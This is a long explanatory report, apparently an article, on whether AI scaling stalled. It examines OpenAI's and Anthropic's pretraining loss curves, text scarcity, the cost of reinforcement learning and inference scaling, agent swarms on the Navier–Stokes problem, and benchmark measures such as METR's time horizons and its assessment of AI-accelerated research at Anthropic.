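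These gains came with substantial new abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relays Pachocki's account that answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki also wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

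### Doubts about the measurement

A fixed set of OpenAI's own code is a narrow test, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. OpenAI also had more reason to improve on code than on other kinds of text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Raising that share would lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if the model predicted other text no better. Apple's experiments with general web text showed that this kind of divergence is possible.

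A second complication is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose a model scores 0.913 on a file that contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model scores 0.961. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the figures could understate the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the plateau would look flatter than it was. The switch came in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

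Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss is a flawed basis for a limit because a developer can make the measured loss worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the weight updates shrink towards the end of a run. The final product need not suffer, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. A change in the training recipe could therefore move the curve without a matching change in what the model can do.

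Low loss is also an imperfect sign of ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers do not consider a low perplexity score proof of accuracy. If a model raises the probability it gives to tokens it already guesses correctly from 80% to 90%, its loss falls, but it gets no more tokens right. OpenAI's o3 reasoning model was much more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher pretraining loss (0.902 against 0.876), because pretraining loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning.

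None of these doubts easily explains the size of the 2026 fall. A biased test or a change of recipe could exaggerate it, but the models also improved greatly at tasks unrelated to predicting OpenAI's code.

### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days later, on 4 December, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's series of loss values in reply. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. The two companies use different test data, so Anthropic's lower values don't show that Claude predicts text better than GPT. The companies' rates of improvement are easier to compare. The rates below are calculated from the published values.

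| Period | Models compared | Fall in loss | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview to the unreleased model | 0.025 | 0.043 |

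Anthropic's loss stayed flat across three successive Sonnet models during the same months as the reports about Orion. The plateau therefore appeared at two companies, though the Sonnet models were all mid-sized. Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger model that SemiAnalysis said had scaled properly, was never released.

The 2026 speed-up is much weaker at Anthropic. Its latest rate is about double its average from 2023 to April 2026, compared with a factor of seven at OpenAI. Even the doubling depends on the unreleased model, which is dated from when it existed inside the company, while other models are dated from release. Among released models, loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn, a rate of about 0.03 a year at most, close to the 2023 rate. The released models alone show that pretraining kept improving after the flat stretch, but they don't support 机器之心's description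 of the Anthropic curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026.

### Why loss fell faster

OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems doing research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. It does not specify how much each factor mattered. This affects any forecast, because investment that matures all at once gives a single large gain, while automation could keep increasing the rate of progress. Pachocki expects automation might bring a rush of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

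In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for the first reading in more detail. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date matches the bend in METR's graph. In gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and computing power in several runs of increasing size. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

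Anthropic's curve bends less sharply than OpenAI's, which fits gw's account. If AI research assistants were the main cause, both companies should show a sharp bend, since both use them heavily. A failure and recovery specific to OpenAI would produce one only at OpenAI. The comparison is weak, because the test sets differ and Anthropic's series has few points, but it gives some reason to expect OpenAI's rate to fall as the backlog runs out. If the rate stayed at 0.156 for another year, that would be evidence against gw's account.

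It is harder to determine how much of the improvement came from scale, because OpenAI's graph plots it against date rather than training compute. Raschka reads the curve as evidence that pretraining never plateaued, but he still wants to see it plotted against compute. The compute exponent of 0.05 from 2020 implies that cutting the loss from 0.913 to 0.761 takes about 38 times the compute if nothing else changes. That exponent came from web text, so the figure is only a rough guide, but without OpenAI's compute totals, outsiders can't tell whether the company used more than that or far less.

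Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 study, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. The trend that Transformer described puts GPT-4 at about 10^25, so Anthropic lowered its loss with less than ten times the compute of a 2023 model. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which he thinks now accounts for most of the growth in ability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

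Pretraining kept improving, so it didn't stall for long. But a large part of the improvement at Anthropic came from better use of compute. This weakens the simplest case for scaling, because the scaling hypothesis predicts gains from more compute with broadly the same methods. The falling curves are consistent with the 2020 scaling laws but don't test them.

### Whether the text is running out

The Information's sources said Orion's gains were modest because companies were running short of high-quality text. Under Hoffmann's formula, such a shortage would cause a plateau for any developer that kept adding parameters without adding text.

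The best-known estimate of the stock of public text written by people comes from *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They put it at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would use up the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

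That window has now opened, and loss fell faster in its first year than in the three years before. Hoffmann's formula suggests one reason. For a run of 10^26 operations, it recommends a model of about 330 billion parameters trained on about 50 trillion tokens, which is a sixth of the estimated stock of text, or half of the low-end estimate. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, so by this estimate they didn't need all the available text. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the models the formula was fitted to. Developers also often train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner.

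A total token count also hides shortages of particular kinds of data. Fifty trillion tokens of general web pages would not make up for a lack of good code or scientific reasoning. The complaint in 2024 was about high-quality data, which a developer can run short of long before it runs out of web pages.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, is the usual answer. In 2024, The Information's sources said that synthetic data made Orion resemble older models too closely, while SemiAnalysis credited it with much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement. The two reports are consistent because the result depends on which model writes the text. Anthropic used a larger model to write for a smaller one, which could learn things from the text that it hadn't already learned. When older models write for a newer and larger one, the newer model learns to predict their habits, including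 their mistakes, and the extra text contains little that the older models lacked.

Model-generated text can add new information if something outside the model checks it. If a model writes a thousand programs and the developer keeps only those that pass their tests, the remaining programs carry information the model didn't have about which attempts worked. This method suits code and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking, much better than history or law. A shortage of human text would therefore affect some fields more than others, and OpenAI's curve, which covers only code, would be one of the last places for it to appear.

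Neither company has published the size or composition of its 2026 training sets. The loss curves show that pretraining kept improving that year despite any shortage of text. They don't show how much faster it would have improved with more human writing, or how long synthetic data can make up the difference.

### Two verdicts from Stanford

Two reports associated with Stanford appeared to disagree in 2026. The AI Index, the university's annual compilation of data about AI, described capability as "not plateauing". A panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes experts every few years to assess the field, found that scaling was running into limits on data and compute.

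The AI Index described results, while the AI100 panel described one of the inputs that produce them. Results can keep improving when an input is scarce if developers use it better or improve something else. OpenAI did both. From 2023 to the end of 2025, its pretraining loss hardly moved, but its models became much more capable, chiefly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Compute was a real constraint during those years, since a training run that followed the old trend would have occupied a large part of OpenAI's processors for months.

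The two verdicts are compatible, because the panel did not conclude that the constraints were ending progress, and the Index did not credit the progress to ever larger pretraining runs. The panel's point about compute has better support than its point about data. You's processor counts and OpenAI's decision to pretrain GPT-5 at a smaller scale both show developers holding back because they lacked chips. The evidence for a shortage of text consists mostly of insiders' remarks from 2024 and an estimate whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit.

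## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning count as scaling

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning drove most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, so whether scaling stalled in those years depends on whether these methods count as scaling. Reinforcement learning uses compute to change the model, while longer reasoning uses it to produce each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, used both.

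### How a checkable reward changes a model

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It can answer at once, which works 20% of the time, or write out the partial products first, which works 80% of the time. After pretraining, it answers at once 90% of the time, so its overall success rate is 26%.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model attempts many such problems. It picks its words partly at random, so some attempts take each route. A program checks each answer against the known result and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm raises the score of a route that does better than the model's average and lowers the score of one that does worse. The size of the change depends on how often the model takes the route and how far the route's success rate is from the average. The formula from pretraining turns the scores back into probabilities.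 With a step size of 10, the model writes out the products in 25% of attempts after one round, 75% after two and 97% after three. Its success rate rises from 26% before the first round to 35%, 65% and 78% after these rounds.

The model already wrote out the products now and then, and the reward made it do so usually, without anyone showing it a worked solution. In a real model, training adjusts the probability of every token in every attempt, so it also makes useful reasoning steps, such as checking a result, more common. The success rate can then rise above this toy model's 80% limit.

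A pass or fail carries little information, however. In pretraining the model receives a correction for every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens for a single reward of 1 or 0. Ord estimates in the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as pretraining. And a model that never succeeds earns no reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Questions about the Future of AI* that smarter models have a better sense of what to try when stuck, so they can learn from rarer rewards. Better pretraining should therefore make reinforcement learning more productive.

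### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A standard transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working before its answer, it does about 10,000 times as much arithmetic, and it can read its earlier results as it goes. Reinforcement learning makes the extra length useful. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gave the first reasoning models a modest gain at a fixed length and a much larger one by letting them make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

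Making many attempts at a problem in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 10 attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 99% of the time. But something has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy for a program that must pass tests and hard for a legal opinion. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so if the model can't find the key idea, more attempts may not help.

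### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI used a very large amount of inference-time compute to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on every Millennium problem still open. Each agent ran on an unreleased model and could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

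Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them that solution, and used the company's coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes effort used 2.7 million messages and some 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes executives who put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

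The run doesn't show that 10,000 agents were necessary. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that expensive comparison. It is also uncertain whether all the ideas originated in the run. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw two mathematicians' unpublished work on a related problem, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

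Ord estimates that a swarm of *n* agents running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works *n*^λ times as fast as one agent, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for the Navier–Stokes run, its 10,000 agents would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would have needed one to six years to do the same work, but the swarm would have used 16 to 100 times as much compute.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that adding agents mainly speeds up the work. The largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. A hundred agents did far better than 10 or 30 within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam interprets the available experiments as showing logarithmic or weaker gains on harder problems. However, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams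 beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agent had ample time, and that only a team finished one of the tasks.

Limited memory could explain such cases. GPT-5.6 Sol can process about a million tokens at once, and beyond that it must continue from a compressed summary. The average Navier–Stokes agent wrote about 13 million tokens, far more than that. Ord suspects that the returns to longer reasoning weaken once the limit is reached, which would make extra agents better value.

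### Ord's case that the gains are too expensive

Ord starts from the claim that gains are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Multiplying inference-time compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

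Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an earlier essay by Ord, explains why charts with a logarithmic cost axis make results look better than they are. Each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. If a model scores 20% at $1 a question, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100, the three points form a straight line, which looks like steady progress. But going from 20% to 50% costs an extra $9 a question, and going from 50% to 80% costs an extra $90. The cost of each correct answer rises from $5 to $20 to $125.

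OpenAI's o3 was an extreme case. In December 2024 a preview version did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. At its more expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost per puzzle had since risen from $20 to $200 at the cheaper setting, and presumably from $3,000 to $30,000 at the more expensive one. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a person could be hired online to solve a puzzle for less than $5.

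Reinforcement learning looks even worse by this measure. On the o1 charts, its line is half as steep as the line for inference, so Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart supports the estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the AIME score from 26% to 88%. Fitting straight lines gives about 4,000-fold from the o1 charts and 7,000-fold from the later one, so Ord's round figure of 10,000 is on the high side.

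Ord then explains that reinforcement learning still looked like a bargain because developers began with very little of it. Patel cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning when a pretrained model cost hundreds of millions. In the table below, pretraining costs $100 million, and each row multiplies the spending on reinforcement learning by ten.

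| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Extra cost of the step | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $101 million | | |
| $10 million | $110 million | $9 million | 1.1× |
| $100 million | $200 million | $90 million | 1.8× |
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $900 million | 5.5× |
| $10 billion | $10.1 billion | $9 billion | 9.2× |

Ord estimates that each step improves the model about as much as letting it use three times as many reasoning tokens. If the developer spends $300 million a year on answering customers, tripling the tokens would cost another $600 million a year. The $9 million and $90 million steps cost much less than that, but the $900 million step costs more than a year of the extra tokens. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

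Each early GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord estimates that matching one of those steps would take 1,000 times the compute for inference or a million times the compute for reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4's 200,000 processors, the million-fold increase would require a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that only inference could still scale, and the extra compute it uses is needed again for every answer.

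The table also shows a weakness in the argument, because how far reinforcement learning remains worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on answering customers would have to spend $10 billion more to triple the tokens, so even the $9 billion step would make sense if it had the chips. Ord's forecast has also become less abrupt. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord saw room for about two more tenfold increases and expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. It is too early to test that forecast. The October 2025 essay also treated pretraining as stalled, but pretraining loss began falling again in 2026.

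### Efficiency, prices and cheaper copies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it. But reinforcement learning can make it possible to solve tasks that no amount of inference would solve, and Ord's exchange rate is meaningless for those. The article also says that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the data on it are thin. Both training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, and OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis of the first chart.

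A more systematic study appeared in October 2025. leonericsson (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a blog post about the research paper of the same name, calls it the first structured attempt to study how the method scales. The researchers used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

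Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and B = 1, the score is 25% at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 75% at ten times C_mid and 79% at a hundred times. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the first three points lie on a straight line, like the lines Ord measured, but after that the gains shrink sharply.

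The S-curve supports Ord's pessimism about any single training recipe, and Ord also reads the straight lines as the middle of an S-curve. But the researchers found that some changes to the recipe mainly reduced the compute needed, while others changed the ceiling. Developers can therefore keep improving models by changing recipes, so a forecast that only multiplies compute under the old recipe is too pessimistic.

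The price of a given ability also falls quickly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, matched GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, relays OpenAI's report that Terra and the smaller Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on a test of long professional tasks at about one-sixteenth of the cost. Willison also notes that Fable 5 scored 80% on a software engineering test, against 64.6% for OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of a saving depends heavily on the test. A price cut can also reflect better chips or thinner margins. But if the cost of a given ability halves with each generation, five generations cancel a 30-fold increase in reasoning. This helps people who want last year's best performance, but not those who want this year's, who still pay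 for the long reasoning.

Developers can also turn the recurring cost into a one-off cost through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of an expensive one. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1 attempt out of 100. The developer pays for 100 attempts at each of many such problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains a smaller model to produce them directly. If the smaller model succeeds half the time, users need about two attempts instead of 100. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it used Claude 3.5 Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies don't publish how much of the fall in prices comes from distillation.

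Spending on AI also rises when people give it larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring AI's cost as a share of what a person would charge. If a model does a one-hour job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and a ten-hour job for $50 that a person would do for $1,000, its cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the person's. Only a rising share would make AI less competitive with human labour. The o3 preview cost at least 40 times as much as a person on each puzzle, so it fits Ord's complaint. The Navier–Stokes run does not, because a few million dollars is much less than universities have paid mathematicians to work on a question that was open for about 90 years.

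Logarithmic returns also matter less when a task's value depends on reaching a threshold, such as solving a problem. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that these returns could limit widespread use but still leave room for a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem. Results from autumn 2026 support this and suggest that such queries could cost far less. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of compute per question at the level its Pro subscribers get.

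### Which scaling stalled

Reinforcement learning counts as scaling in the ordinary sense because it uses compute to change a model's weights. Longer reasoning at inference doesn't, because the weights stay the same. Ord similarly describes inference as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. Distillation blurs this distinction because it trains another model on the outputs of long reasoning.

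When Sutskever and The Obsolete Newsletter described a slowdown in 2024, they meant the scaling of pretraining, and they were largely right about that until the end of 2025.

Ord uses "scaling" for compute spent on pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In an October 2025 essay, Ord credited reinforcement learning with allowing "the scaling era to continue", and estimated that reinforcement-learning compute had grown roughly a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Ord's objection is to how much further gains would cost, which is compatible with rapid progress up to that point.

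OpenAI's researchers use "scaling" most broadly, for any reliable way of turning compute into performance, and some call swarms of agents a new scaling law. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Someone who said in 2025 that scaling had stalled could therefore have been right about pretraining but wrong about total compute.

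Growth in the total also hides which abilities have improved. Ord points out that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree inference, helps mainly with abilities that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train. Ord thinks benchmarks have therefore become a poorer guide to what models can do elsewhere.

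## Whether rising test scores show rising ability

Ord's doubt about benchmarks matters because both sides of the debate argue mostly from test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed grading method. Researchers can rank models that have taken the same benchmark, but the ranking applies only to the kinds of task it contains, and it becomes uninformative once the models all score close to the maximum.

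### Saturated tests

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, saturated in about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

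MMLU scores nearly stopped rising after 2023, but scores on harder tests kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026. Companies' private tests also become too easy. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic lowered its confidence in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate.

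Replacing a test that is no longer useful interrupts the record of progress, because a score of 45% on one exam can't be compared with 90% on another. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by combining many tests into an index and by measuring tasks in terms of how long people take to complete them.

### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links tests through the models that took more than one of them. It assumes that every model has a single ability and every test a single difficulty, which together determine the score:

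score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose a = 1, and model A scores 27% on an old test while model B scores 73%. A is then one unit below the test's difficulty and B is one unit above it, so B is two units ahead of A. On a newer test, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, so C is two units ahead of B. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

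The formula also treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal gains of one unit, whether or not users would notice equal improvements. The index can cover only tests that people have written and can grade. If developers train their models to do well on such tests, the index rises with the scores.

By Epoch's count, the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Points have no meaning outside the index, so forecasters convert them into task length, measured in hours. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives their rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the length of task a model completes 80% of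 the time. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means that tasks get about seven times longer each year, and 16.4 points means nearly ten times longer.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that fitted lines to OpenAI's loss figures, introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

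*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates an AI agent's time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred tasks. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The agent's time horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

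Claude Opus 4.5's estimated success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates of the model's time horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds at a given rate, as 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. A curve through those two points implies success on about 72% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour tasks. Near the 50% horizon, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only ten percentage points. An error of ten points in the measured success rate can therefore double or halve the estimated horizon.

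Lee lists the 50% horizons of successive leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR had already enlarged its task set in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR (2026) found its new estimates generally fell within the old intervals.

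Progress on these tasks has not stalled, even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of the interval. If it was 5 hours, horizons doubled every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If it was 12 hours, they doubled every 4.7 months, and if it was 66 hours, every 3.5 months. All three are faster than METR's original estimate of about seven months, for models released since 2019, but the interval is too wide to show how much growth sped up.

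METR's published series has hardly changed since. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam gives that model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. Later values are mostly extrapolated from an index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Measuring horizons that long directly is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

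### What an hour on the chart means

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks and technical paper but called the chart's vertical axis arbitrary. The chart placed GPT-4 at 4 minutes, but they thought one could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. The tasks all came from software, where AI developers had probably concentrated their extra training data.

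Marcus and Davis are right about the level of the time horizon, which METR itself expects to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of work. The trend depends less on the choice of tasks. A change of tasks that multiplied every model's horizon by the same number would not affect the doubling time, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. The trend also held after Marcus and Davis wrote, though it underestimated growth. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to about 5 hours by February 2026, and METR's estimate that month was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.

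Marcus and Davis quoted a social media prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents were succeeding on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, by the company's own count.

Part of the difference arises because METR times people it hires who know nothing about a task when they start. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for a year might need a fraction of that time. The tasks are also unusually tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites METR's messiness scale, on which writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 out of 16. The tasks in METR's two main sources averaged 3.2, and none exceeded 8.

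### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has accelerated comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though its researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

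The unreleased models matter a lot here, as they did for Anthropic's pretraining loss. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz finds the report alarming, but grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement.

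METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but it had also been adding compute before October 2025, and only a change in the growth rate could explain a change in the pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without that AI.

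Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The remaining evidence includes informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

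METR also said it might have overstated the result because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the second concern, since the curve is flat for eight months of METR's 20-month baseline.

### Other readings of the acceleration

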